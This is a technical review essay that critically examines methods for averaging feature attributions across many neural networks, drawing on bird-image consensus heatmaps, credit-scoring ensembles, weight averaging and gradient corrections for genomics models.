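The team tested the consensus by comparing it with the outlines of the birds. They used average precision, which ranks the pixels by score and measures how well those inside the outline come before those outside. It is 1 if every pixel of the bird outranks every pixel of the background. With LIME, the consensus reached a mean of 0.704, compared with 0.643 for the best single network. With SmoothGrad, it beat the best single network only narrowly, by 0.818 to 0.798.

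An average collects features that only one network uses as well as those that several share. The consensus's better match with the outline therefore does not establish that it shows the features most networks have in common, which is how Li and colleagues describe it. For example, a picture might have six patches of equal size, three on the bird and three in the background. One network gives the head 0.6 and a branch 0.3, another gives the wing 0.6 and the sky 0.3, and a third gives the tail 0.6 and a leaf 0.3. All other scores are zero. Each network has an average precision of 0.67. The plain average ranks the three bird patches first and has an average precision of 1, although no two networks gave the same patch a score above zero. The real networks did share some of their evidence, since their LIME explanations of the bird pictures had cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.89 with the consensus.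 The published results do not show how much of the gain comes from shared features and how much from covering more of the bird.

In the outline test, Li and colleagues also assume that the useful evidence in a picture with one object lies on the object. But a network could recognise a duck partly by the water around it, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the water and match the outline less well. If the networks relied on different parts of the background, averaging their explanations would make these parts fade and improve the match, even though every network had used the background. A part that all the networks relied on would remain in the consensus. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of explanations for poultry disease detection, raises the objection about shared background, and adds that the method does not test whether the networks agree more than they would by chance.

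One alternative is to change the picture and see whether the prediction changes. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a collection of artificial birds for this purpose, and researchers can remove individual parts from each bird. If removing the beak changes the prediction, a faithful explanation should give the beak a high score, regardless of how much of the outline it covers.

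The consensus also matched objects' outlines less closely in more crowded pictures. Li and colleagues show examples of only partial matches from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. They had not adapted the networks to COCO, so either the crowded scenes or the unfamiliar data could have caused the mismatch.

### The consensus score as a guide to accuracy

Networks with higher consensus scores were generally more accurate. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad, and on the birds it was 0.91 and 0.88. The team repeated the LIME experiment on photographs of cars, flowers and food, with about 20 networks for each, and found correlations of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.91. They suggest that the score could help rank networks when few or no labelled test images are available.

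The ImageNet correlation comes mainly from the weaker networks. Among the 51 networks, out of 81, with an accuracy above 75%, the published LIME scores have a correlation with accuracy of only about 0.03. For the 62 bird networks above 75%, the same calculation gives about 0.6. Narrowing the range of accuracy lowers almost any correlation, but on ImageNet the correlation almost disappears. Li and colleagues note that the relation disappears among the ResNets. An ordinary ResNet50 had an accuracy of 76.3% and a LIME score of 0.858, while a modified ResNet152 had a higher accuracy, 80.1%, and a lower score, 0.793. The score can therefore identify a poor ImageNet network but is almost no help in choosing among good ones.

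Most of the committee's members were fairly accurate, which probably explains some of the correlation. The consensus then mostly reflects accurate networks, and a weak network that works differently will score low. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) illustrates the limits of this, using answers rather than explanations. Eight combinations of model and reasoning mode read the symbols on eye-test charts. Their agreement with the majority answer correlated at 0.998 with their accuracy, because the most common answer was correct on most charts. But on one chart all the symbols pointed right, and the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so the majority could be correct for the wrong reason.

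The same study points out that each model contributes to the consensus it is compared with, and suggests excluding a model from the consensus when scoring it. Each network contributes little to the committee of 81, but excluding one ResNet would still leave many closely related networks in the consensus.

Li and colleagues also report that the consensus score may be related to how easily people can interpret a network. They ranked five networks by the score and compared the result with two other rankings. One came from Network Dissection, which counts the units in a network that respond to recognisable things such as colours or object parts. The other came from about thirty people, who judged which of two explanations better revealed a network's reasoning. The three rankings were identical except that Network Dissection swapped the top two networks. Ranking the networks by accuracy gives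 nearly the same order, with only the third and fourth places reversed, so the comparison cannot separate ease of interpretation from accuracy.

### The choice of committee members

Li and colleagues regard the consensus as an explanation of the data rather than of any one model. They write p(f | M) for the importance of features f to a model M, and average over the models:

p(f) = ∫ p(f | M) p(M) dM

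The result depends on p(M), the weight of each model. The team averaged over the networks in a public library, so the library's contents effectively determined these weights. Of the 81 ImageNet networks, 35 were ResNets or close relatives (ResNeXt, Res2Net and versions with added squeeze-and-excitation components), as were 34 of the 85 bird networks. A design with many published variants therefore counts many times, whether or not each variant adds independent evidence. All the designs were convolutional, and the team left transformers to later work.

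Different designs can highlight very different things. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that the explanations of their six designs had little in common, even where the networks predicted people's ratings well. They concluded that no single network's explanation can be assumed to show what people respond to, though one design might be right or several might complement each other. They combined the networks' predictions and explained the combined predictor, rather than averaging the explanations, so their explanation describes an actual model.

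To test how much the choice of members matters, Li and colleagues formed 20 further committees, each consisting of the same 16 ResNets and 10 to 20 other networks drawn at random. They compared the ResNets' consensus scores with those from the full committee and found an average correlation of 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The ResNets made up between 44% and 62% of each committee, although the team calls the committees independent. The high correlation therefore shows that the other members hardly affected how the ResNets ranked, but not that a committee without ResNets would give similar results.

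Smaller committees gave almost the same consensus. The team drew bird networks at random, 20 times for each committee size, and measured how well the LIME consensus matched the outlines. With about 15 networks, the match was close to that of all 85, and the team suggests that five may be enough. LIME took about 15 seconds per network and image on one graphics processor, so the full bird committee needs about 21 minutes per image, while 15 networks need less than four. However, changing the committee's size does not remove what all the bird networks kept from their training on ImageNet.

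The team also admitted only well-known networks with good performance. Some selection is necessary because random guessers would make the consensus uniform. In the preprint of the same title, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) wrote that this selection "certainly would bring some bias". The journal version says that it probably would, but with few problems in practice because people would choose these networks anyway. That is a fair defence for someone who wants to know what popular networks use, but the selection matters more for explaining the data, because good networks outside the library may use other evidence.

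### Heatmaps compared with bills and wings

A bird's outline covers the whole bird, even if the species can be identified by its bill. *Improving Explanations of Image Classification with Ensembles of Learners* (Ahamed, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) used more specific regions, comparing the averaged heatmaps of several networks with the areas that people considered important. The same team published an extended version a month later, *Improving Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022). Most of the networks in a committee had the same design and differed only in the random starting weights of their final part, so the method is closer to averaging over seeds than to combining different designs.

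The team collected 14,380 photographs of 66 bird species and trained networks to answer questions about one part of the bird, such as whether its bill was short, medium or long. They measured the distance between a point that annotators had marked on each bill and the heatmap's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by their scores. Other networks learned to recognise six wing patterns, and in one example the team averaged the heatmaps of 11 of these networks. They compared the wing heatmaps with wing outlines in 594 pictures from another collection. In both tasks, the averaged heatmap matched the marked point or region better than the individual heatmaps did on average.

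For the centre of mass, this outcome is close to a mathematical certainty. Suppose one network's centre lies 3 cm to the left of the bill and another's lies 3 cm to the right. Their average distance from the bill is 3 cm, but the centre of the averaged heatmap lies on the bill. If all the heatmaps have positive scores with the same total, the distance for the averaged map cannot exceed the average of the individual distances. Only the size of the improvement is therefore informative. Li and colleagues set a harder test by comparing their consensus with the best single network.

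Pazzani and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions in which dermatologists had marked features that help diagnose melanoma. They averaged the explanations of five networks and measured how much the result overlapped with the marked regions, dividing the area shared by the two by the total area they cover together. Averaging increased the overlap noticeably for Grad-CAM and LIME but only slightly for Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, and an increase is not automatic. The team suggests that the last two methods improved less because they score single pixels rather than regions.

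The marked regions show what people would look at, which may differ from what a network uses. A network could recognise the species from its head and infer the wing pattern, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the head. Pazzani and colleagues call a closer match with the marked region a more accurate explanation, but it could also mean that the heatmap describes the network less well. They also found that experienced bird watchers preferred the averaged heatmaps. This is useful for designing explanations for bird watchers, but the bird watchers could not have judged how the networks worked.

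### A committee with different kinds of model

*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) combined three very different kinds of model on tables of data with two possible classes. The first was a k-nearest-neighbours model, which predicts the most common class among the k training cases most similar to a new case. The second was a random forest, which takes a majority vote of many decision trees. The third was a neural network.

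Each model needed its own attribution method. For nearest neighbours, the team took the closest training cases from each class. A feature scored high if the new case was much further from the other class than from the predicted one on that feature. For the forest, they followed the case down each tree and added up the impurity (how mixed the classes are) at the points where the tree used a feature. Trees that voted for the other class counted against that feature. For the neural network, they used DeepLIFT. They rejected LIME and SHAP because the explanations from both changed too much when the input changed slightly.

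They rescaled each attribution to length 1 and averaged the three. If one model predicted the other class, they first reversed the signs of its attribution so that all three referred to the same class. Unlike the LIME formula of Li and colleagues, this average keeps the signs, so opposing scores can cancel. The team gives the example scores v, v and −2v, which average to zero although all three models use the feature. The unit of the average is also unclear, since the three methods measure distances, impurity and changes in output.

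Vascotto and colleagues investigated when such an explanation is robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, which is different from stability under retraining. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, discarded those for which any of the three models changed its prediction, and averaged the rank correlations between the original attribution and those of the remaining copies. The combined attribution was less robust than the neural network's own in all five datasets. On a dataset of bank customers, for example, it scored 66%, compared with 79% for the neural network and 52% for nearest neighbours.

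The team therefore sees the benefit instead in using agreement between the models as a sign that an explanation is robust. In four of the five datasets, more of the altered copies kept their predictions when all three models predicted the same class. On the bank data, 91% did, compared with 49 to 70% when one model disagreed. On the adult dataset the difference was small, at 78% against 74 to 77%. However, this measures the stability of predictions rather than explanations. Models tend to disagree on cases near the border between the classes, where a small change can easily alter a prediction.

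Vascotto and colleagues tested more directly whether the cases with robust explanations were the ones on which the models agreed. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The combined attribution scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on four datasets. It scored 0.92 on the fifth, a cancer dataset, but the models disagreed on only four of its 50 test cases. On the wine dataset, the neural network's own attributions scored 0.05, which means they were almost always more robust where the models disagreed. The team calls these results preliminary. So far, the results give little reason to treat agreement between models as a sign of a robust explanation.

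## Explaining credit decisions with ensembles drawn from a thousand networks

A lender that refuses a loan often has to give reasons, and if a neural network scored the application, the reasons may come from an attribution. The applicant may treat them as advice, for example to pay off a credit card before applying again. That advice is of little use if retraining the network changes the reasons given for the same application.

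Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often the reasons would change. Their three datasets cover credit card customers who may miss a payment, borrowers who may default, and drivers who may file an insurance claim. For each dataset, they trained 100 models of the best-performing design with different seeds and computed Shapley values for 1,000 people. They used the same random samples for every model, so differences in the Shapley values come from the models, not from the approximation.

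The probability that two of the models gave a typical person different features or signs for the three largest Shapley values was 51% for the card customers, 36% for the borrowers and 43% for the drivers. These figures compare each person with a sample of other people. They rose to 72%, 54% and 48% when the team used a single average applicant as the reference. Contradictions, in which one of the top five features raised the person's risk in one explanation and lowered it in the other, were rarer, at 9%, 10% and 0.6% with the sample as the reference. They were much more common (55%, 29% and 24%) among the 36 best of 1,224 models with various designs and settings.

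The decisions varied less than the explanations. With a threshold that accepts half of all applicants, two models disagreed on 4 to 13% of people. Agreement between explanations had almost no correlation with agreement between predictions for the card customers and drivers, and a weak to moderate correlation for the borrowers. A lender therefore cannot reliably find the unstable explanations by looking for uncertain predictions.

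Models that make the same decisions can give different attributions, because an attribution depends on how the output changes around an applicant, not only on its value for that applicant. Black, Leino and Fredrikson prove an extreme version of this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*. They start with any two-class classifier and any unrelated function g that is bounded and reasonably smooth. Wherever the classifier predicts "repay", they shift g up until it is positive, and wherever it predicts "default", they shift it down until it is negative. The sign of the new function then matches every label of the original classifier. But because shifting a function does not change its slope, the new function has the gradients of g, except in a narrow strip along the border between the classes.

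The theorem concerns agreement on labels, since two networks that gave the same probability for every possible input would also have the same gradients. It describes a possible case rather than a typical one, but real credit models come surprisingly close to it. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the top five features of two retrained networks overlapped by 27% on average, compared with 20% for two different applicants explained by the same network.

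### Three ways to build an ensemble

Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, tested whether ensembles would give applicants more consistent reasons. On each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 small networks with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 16 units. They kept the training data in a fixed order and varied only the starting weights. They left out dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) because these techniques might have reduced the variation under study. A lender that uses them may therefore see less disagreement to begin with.

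From each thousand, they drew 50 separate groups of up to 20 networks, turned each group into an ensemble, and compared the explanations of all 1,225 pairs of ensembles. These comparisons estimate how likely an applicant is to receive the same reasons if the lender replaces its ensemble with another built the same way.

The simplest ensemble combines the outputs of the networks in the group. Its explanations become more stable as the group grows, but slowly, following the square-root law. Ley and colleagues therefore looked for ways to get more variety from each trained network.

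One way to form an ensemble is to average the outputs of noisy copies of a single network. The team made 50 or 100 copies of each network and added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the weights or biases of one layer (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). Noise in the first layer helped most. On HELOC, a dataset of home equity loans, averaging 20 noisy copies of each network raised the share of top-five features on which two networks agreed from about 0.62 to 0.74.

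The other way is to sample networks along a curve between two trained ones. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the complete lists of weights of two networks. A straight line between them usually passes through networks that perform badly, but a bent path can often avoid these. Ley and colleagues used a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ_θ(t) = (1 − t)² ω₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² ω₂,  0 ≤ t ≤ 1

θ is a third list of weights that determines the bend. The formula gives the first network at t = 0 and the second at t = 1, and the midpoint is a quarter of each plus half of θ. Training repeatedly picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, until the loss is low along the whole curve. The ensemble then averages networks from random points on the curve. A group of n networks gives n/2 curves, since each network belongs to one pair.

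Ley and colleagues also combined the two methods by adding noise to each network sampled from a curve.

### How similar the explanations became

The strictest of their main measures, signed-set agreement, counts two explanations as equal only if they have the same top five features with the same signs, in any order. The table shows how often two ensembles agreed by this measure when each used four trained networks and SmoothGrad explanations.

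| Dataset | Features | Single network | Plain ensemble | Noise | Curves | Noise and curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| German Credit | 70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Adult Income | 6 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Default Credit | 90 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

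The combined method did best on every dataset, but the number of features matters at least as much. On the two datasets with 70 and 90 features, two ensembles still rarely gave the same five reasons. A more lenient measure, the share of the top five reasons on which both ensembles agreed, reached about 0.75, so an applicant would typically see one or two of the five change. The German Credit networks also classified 93% of the training cases correctly but only 73% of the test cases, so they had probably memorised much of the training data, and their gradients may partly reflect noise.

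The gains were smaller with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, because single networks already agreed more often. On German Credit, ensembles built from curves alone did worse than plain ones (0.22 versus 0.27).

Ley and colleagues claim an improvement of up to fivefold over plain ensembles for a fixed number of trained networks. Most of their evidence, however, is about how many networks a lender must train to reach a given similarity. With input gradients on Adult Income, a plain ensemble needed 20 networks to pass 60% signed-set agreement, while the combined method needed four. On HELOC, the plain ensemble needed 12 networks to reach about 40%, and the combined method needed two. For a fixed number of networks, similarity improves less. In the published results for four networks, the combined method at most roughly triples any score, and the largest relative gains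 occur where the scores are low.

The comparison also counts only trained networks. As Ley and colleagues point out, ten networks with 50 noisy copies each mean running 500 networks for every decision. The count also leaves out a third set of trained weights, θ, which defines the bend in the curve between two networks. They kept the extra training small by training both ends and the bend together from scratch instead of connecting finished networks, and they checked that the ends were close to what separate training would have produced.

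A lender whose networks take little compute to train can simply use more of them. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the typical applicant's chance of keeping the same five reasons was about 50% with single networks and 95% with plain ensembles of 20 networks.

These numbers don't measure whether the reasons are correct. An explanation method that named the same five features for every applicant would score a perfect 1. In the noise experiments, the explanations could keep growing more similar as the team increased σ, even while the networks' accuracy fell. Ley and colleagues therefore chose the amount of noise that gave the most similar explanations without lowering accuracy by more than 1%. This limit protects the predictions, but it does not test whether the explanations improved. The team also warns that consistent explanations can still be biased if the data or the models are.

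### When the ensemble's explanation equals the average of its members' explanations

One can compute a consensus attribution from an ensemble either by explaining the networks' combined output or by explaining each network and averaging the explanations. For some attribution methods, both give the same result.

Let the ensemble's output be the average F(x) = (1/n) Σ f_i(x), and let φ_k(x; f) be the score that a method gives feature k when it explains f. The two ways agree if the method is linear in the model, meaning that φ_k(x; af + bg) = a φ_k(x; f) + b φ_k(x; g) for any models f and g and any numbers a and b. Applying this rule to F gives:

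φ_k(x; F) = (1/n) Σ φ_k(x; f_i)

Input gradients are linear, which is why averaging the saliency maps of the retrained classifiers gave exactly the saliency map of their ensemble. Integrated Gradients is also linear, as long as every network uses the same baseline.

For Shapley values, the formula that Brunet and colleagues use makes the linearity visible:

φ_k(x; f) = (1/M) Σ_S [1 / C(M−1, |S|)] · E[ f(x with S and k) − f(x with S) ]

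M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes k. C(M−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. "x with S" is an input that takes the features in S from the applicant and all others from a randomly drawn reference person, and E is the average over reference people. The model appears only in the difference between two outputs, and the weights on this difference do not depend on it. The Shapley values of the networks' average output are therefore the average of the networks' Shapley values, if all the networks use the same reference people. If the software estimates Shapley values by sampling, the equality is exact only when every network also gets the same samples.

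The equality no longer holds when a non-linear step comes before the averaging. If one network gives a feature an attribution of +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the ensemble's attribution is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 0.4. Scaling each attribution to length 1, or keeping only each network's top five features, also changes the result.

A less obvious failure occurs when the ensemble averages probabilities but the explanation is about logits. A logit is the number that a network converts into a probability p. For two classes, it equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose two networks estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and the gradients of their logits are as follows.

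| | Probability | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.50 | +1.00 | −2.00 |
| Network B | 0.99 | +4.00 | −1.00 |
| Average of the two explanations | | +2.50 | −1.50 |
| Explanation of the ensemble's own log-odds | 0.745 | +0.76 | −1.34 |

The average makes income the main reason, but the ensemble's probability depends more on debt. Network B's probability is already close to 1, so even a large change in its logit hardly changes it. Multiplying the gradient of a logit by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the probability, and this factor is 0.25 for network A but only 0.0099 for network B. The gradient of the ensemble's probability for income is therefore (0.25 × 1 + 0.0099 × 4) / 2, or about 0.145. Dividing this by the ensemble's p(1 − p), which is 0.745 × 0.255, converts it back to a logit gradient and gives the 0.76 in the table.

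Ensembles that decide by majority vote don't fit the derivation either. A voted label stays constant until enough members change their predictions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Black and colleagues use such a vote and average the members' gradients for the winning class. This averaged gradient explains the members' average output for that class, not the vote.

### Explaining a decision that one network made

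The main objection is that a lender may use one network to decide and the ensemble only to explain. The explanation then describes a function that never scored the applicant. If network B in the example made the decision alone, income would matter far more than debt, yet the ensemble's explanation puts debt first. An applicant who paid off debt because of that explanation might see little change in the score.

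Brunet and colleagues concede that explanations which differ between models may each be faithful to their own model, but add that without some guarantee about how long a model will stay in use, a faithful explanation may be of little value to the applicant, or even harmful. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused the loan needs an explanation of the network that refused it. But an applicant who plans to try again next year will probably face a retrained network. The consensus may then be the better guide, because an average over many networks tends to resemble the next network's attribution more closely than a single network's does. Ley and colleagues did not test whether applicants who follow the consensus would do better with later networks.

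The objection matters less for data discovery. *But Are You Sure?*, a paper on uncertainty in explanations, points out that explaining one of several near-optimal models may reveal little about the process behind the data.

The lender can also answer the objection by letting the ensemble make the decisions. If the attribution method is linear and the ensemble averages its members' outputs, the averaged attribution explains the deployed model exactly. Ensembles usually predict at least as well as their members, so this shouldn't reduce accuracy. However, the lender must run many networks for each decision, and run them many more times for each explanation, because Shapley values require the outputs for many altered inputs. This is probably feasible for credit scoring. Each HELOC network has only about 12,000 weights, so 500 of them have about 6 million. By comparison, 500 copies of CamemBERT,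 the French text classifier with 110 million weights, would have 55 billion.

Ensembling reduces the influence of the seed on decisions but does not remove it. Black and colleagues compared 24 single networks on German Credit and found that at least two disagreed on 57% of the test applicants. When they compared 24 ensembles of 15 networks each, at least two ensembles disagreed on 18.5% of the applicants.

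The importance of such differences also depends on who makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that research on equally accurate models generally does not test whether their differences affect users' decisions.

### Ensembles that abstain

Black and colleagues deal with the remaining disagreement by letting the ensemble abstain when the vote is close. Each network votes for a class. A statistical test computes the probability of a split at least this uneven between the top two classes if each vote were a fair coin toss. If this probability is at most α, the ensemble returns the winning class, and otherwise it abstains. For any applicant, the probability that the ensemble returns a class other than the one most retrained networks would choose is therefore at most α.

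With α = 0.05, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. Ten networks need a majority of at least nine to one, and twenty need at least fifteen to five. In the experiments, no two of these ensembles gave conflicting answers for the same test case. On the larger of the two credit datasets, which covers 30,000 customers in Taiwan, ensembles of 20 abstained on 2.3% of cases. On German Credit they abstained on 16.5%, and more often for younger applicants (20.5%) than for older ones (13.0%). Someone has to decide these cases in another way, so younger applicants would more often face a wait or a second review.

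Abstaining also made the attributions more consistent, but the effect was large only where the ensembles abstained often, as on German Credit. This fits the findings of Brunet and colleagues, because the test removes applicants on whom the networks' predictions disagree, and many unstable explanations belong to applicants on whom they agree.

### Averaging the weights instead of the outputs

Averaging the weights of several networks produces a single network, which takes much less computation to run than hundreds. Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022), in *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, use this idea in a method called XTab. They train a small network, the mask, together with a classifier. For each row of data, the mask outputs one number per feature, and XTab multiplies each feature by the square of its number before passing it to the classifier. Training favors small numbers, so features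 that do not help end up close to zero. They train the mask several times with different seeds, average the weights, and read the importance of the features from the averaged mask.

The derivation for averaged outputs does not apply here, because the output of a network with averaged weights is generally not the average of the outputs. Suppose a network has one hidden unit that responds to income and another that responds to debt, and its output is the first minus the second. A second network computes the same function, but with the two units in the opposite order. After averaging, each unit responds to half of the income and half of the debt, and both output weights are (1 − 1) / 2 = 0. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for everyone, although both original networks output income minus debt.

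The averaged mask often had a higher loss than the individual masks, but it still ranked the features more reliably. Uçar and Hajiramezanali tested this on artificial data with ten features, three of which mattered in a known order. Because the order was known, the test measured correctness, unlike the similarity scores of Ley and colleagues. XTab found the right order in all ten runs, compared with five for saliency maps and four for TabNet, a neural network for tables with built-in feature selection. The comparison favours XTab, since each of its runs combined several trained masks while the other methods explained one network at a time. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, also gave the right order when the team applied it to a random forest and to boosted trees.

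Weight averaging worked less well for masks with five hidden layers than for shallow ones, though limiting the size of the weights helped. The method is also better suited to global importance than to individual decisions. Uçar and Hajiramezanali found that for a single row, the averaged mask is biased towards the features that matter most across the whole dataset, so an applicant refused for an unusual reason might be given the usual one. The objection about deployed models also applies, because the importance scores come from the averaged mask alone, while the final classifier, trained to recover the lost accuracy, uses the scaled sum of that mask and a newly trained one.

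## Genomics, where averaged attributions serve as the reference answer

In genomics, the aim is usually data discovery. A biologist trains a network to predict some measurement from a DNA sequence, then uses the network's attributions as a guide to which positions in the sequence matter. Averaging attributions over several networks is common, and some teams also treat the average map as the correct answer when they grade other maps.

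DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors attach to short recurring patterns in it, known as motifs, and help to switch genes on or off. An experiment called ChIP-seq finds the stretches of DNA that a given factor attaches to, but these are much longer than a motif, so the experiment does not show which letters attracted the protein. The attributions of a network trained to distinguish bound from unbound stretches may identify these letters, but nobody has a complete list of the correct ones to compare them with.

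### A correction for gradients on DNA

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, found that the way networks receive DNA is a source of noise. In one-hot encoding, each position enters the network as four numbers, with a 1 for the nucleotide present and a 0 for the other three, so C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to 1, so all valid inputs lie on a flat surface, the simplex. The network can also compute outputs for numbers that do not add up to 1, but no training example constrains those outputs. Test sequences lie on the surface too, so erratic behaviour away from it does not reduce measured accuracy.

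The input gradient, however, measures the slope in every direction, including the one that leads off the surface. To remove that part, take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the surface, n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). The perpendicular part of a gradient G is (G·n)n. Since G·n is half the sum of the four gradients, or twice their mean μ, this part equals μ(1, 1, 1, 1). The correction therefore subtracts the mean of the four gradients at each position l from the gradient for each nucleotide a:

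G_corrected(l, a) = G(l, a) − μ(l)

Suppose the gradients for A, C, G and T at one position are 0.9, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Subtracting their mean, 1.0, gives corrected values of −0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. At another position all four gradients are 0.8, so the corrected values are all zero. The uncorrected map shows a high score there, although, to a first-order approximation, replacing one nucleotide with another would not change the output.

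Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient and the surface. In networks trained on artificial sequences, 5 to 15% of the positions in a map had an angle above 60°, where the perpendicular part makes up more than three quarters of the gradient's squared length. The figures for real ChIP-seq data were similar. Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, which suggests that much of this noise comes from the seed. If the noise varies around zero from one network to the next, averaging 50 networks would shrink it about sevenfold. The correction removes it completely, even from a single network, but the team notes that other kinds of noise remain. In silico mutagenesis, which swaps one nucleotide for another in the computer and records the change in output, doesn't need the correction because every altered sequence is still valid DNA.

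### Planted motifs and the average of fifty networks

To test the correction, the team planted motifs in 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 nucleotides, so they knew which positions the attributions should highlight. Each sequence in the positive class contained three to five motifs from a pool for five transcription factors. Motifs for the negative class came from a pool that also included 100 others. The team trained four designs of convolutional network to separate the classes, repeating the training 50 times per design with different starting weights. As with the birds' outlines, an attribution map that is faithful to the network can still score badly, for example if the network relies on only three of a sequence's five motifs.

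Majdandzic and colleagues report that the correction consistently and substantially improved the maps from input gradients (which they call saliency maps), Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients with several baselines. They used three measures of similarity to the planted motifs. One of them, cosine similarity, was almost bound to improve. They subtracted 0.25 from each nucleotide's probability in the reference map, so the four reference values at every position add up to zero and the reference has no perpendicular part. Removing that part from an attribution leaves its dot product with the reference unchanged and makes the attribution shorter, so a positive cosine similarity can only rise. The other two measures provide better evidence because the correction could have made them worse. They test whether the nucleotides inside motifs score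 higher than those outside, using only the score of the nucleotide actually present.

For real ChIP-seq data on ten transcription factors, there was no planted answer. The team therefore built what they call a plausible proxy. For each base design, they trained 50 networks, five for each of ten filter counts between 12 and 30 in the first layer, and averaged their gradient maps. They then measured how far a single network's map lay from this average at each position, before and after the correction:

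reduction = 1 − (distance after / distance before)

A map that moves closer to the average counts as an improvement. This is circular if the aim is to show that the map has moved closer to the biology. Let S be the map of a randomly chosen network, m the mean map over all such networks, and t the map that a perfect experiment would give. The expected squared distances then satisfy:

E‖S − t‖² = E‖S − m‖² + ‖m − t‖²

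The test with the proxy measures only the first term on the right, the variation between networks. It cannot detect the second term, which contains any error the networks share. All 50 networks had nearly the same design and learned from the same sequences, so there is no reason to assume the second term is small.

The proxy has another weakness as a test of this correction. Correcting both the average and the single map cannot increase the distance between them, because it only removes one component of their difference. The distance would fall even if that component contained real biology. If only the single map is corrected, a smaller distance means that the perpendicular part varies between networks more than it persists in their average, which is evidence that the correction removes noise from the random seed. The evidence that it also brings out real motifs comes from the planted motifs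 and from visual comparisons in which corrected maps showed known motifs more cleanly. For several of these comparisons, the team picked sequences with large angles and a convincing result.

To check the proxy directly, one could combine the explanations of many models trained on artificial data and see whether the result is closer to the planted answer than the individual explanations are.

### Correlated genes and drug combinations

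*Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (Janizek, Dincer and colleagues, 2021) carried out a check of this kind for gene expression, which records how active each gene is in a tissue sample. The aim was to find which genes determine whether two drugs work better together against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a model can often use one in place of another without losing accuracy.

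Before turning to the patients, they built 240 datasets with 100 features each and a known set of features that determined the outcome. The features came in three kinds:

- 100 independent random features
- random features that included ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.99 within each group
- real gene measurements from 223 leukaemia samples

The outcome followed one of four formulas: a linear formula, a sum of one-feature functions with a kink at zero, a sum of products of two features, or a sum of conditions such as "the first feature is positive and the second negative". Each of the 12 combinations had 20 datasets.

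The team ranked the features by importance and plotted how many true features had appeared by each place in the ranking. With ten true features, the area under this curve is 950 for a perfect ranking and about 500 for a random one, so they defined the score as (area − 500) / 450, which is about 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. With independent features and a linear outcome, all five methods ranked the features perfectly. With real gene measurements and a non-linear outcome, all of them did poorly, including neural networks explained with Shapley values.

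Choosing the most accurate model did not solve the problem. On two datasets with correlated groups, the team trained 20 linear models, 20 boosted-tree models and 20 neural networks on resampled versions of the data. Across all 60 models, lower test error went with better rankings (correlations of −0.77 and −0.82). Among the neural networks alone, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.22, and neither was statistically significant. Twenty networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but test error is clearly more useful for choosing a kind of model than for choosing which of the 20 networks to explain.

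On the datasets with real gene measurements and non-linear outcomes, ensembles of 20 models recovered more of the true features on average than single models did, and their results varied less. The improvement was statistically significant in all four comparisons the team plotted. The ensembles' attributions also changed less when the team resampled the data, and gave more weight to a small number of features. Janizek and colleagues argue that this happens because spurious correlations cancel out over repeated training while the true signal stays. That can only work if the true gene has at least a slight advantage over its substitutes in the data, because no number of models could separate two genes that always had identical values.

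This is better evidence for combining models than a comparison with an average map, because the reference answer does not come from the models. But the method tested differs from averaging attributions over seeds in two ways. The team trained each model on a bootstrap sample, a set of cases drawn at random with replacement and as large as the original dataset, so the ensemble also averages over the choice of data. They also explained the ensemble's combined output instead of averaging its members' explanations. These two procedures would give different scores on this benchmark, because it uses a form of Shapley value that scores a feature by how much it reduces the test error, and squared error is not linear in a model's output. The benchmark therefore supports explaining an ensemble, and only indirectly supports averaging its members' explanations.

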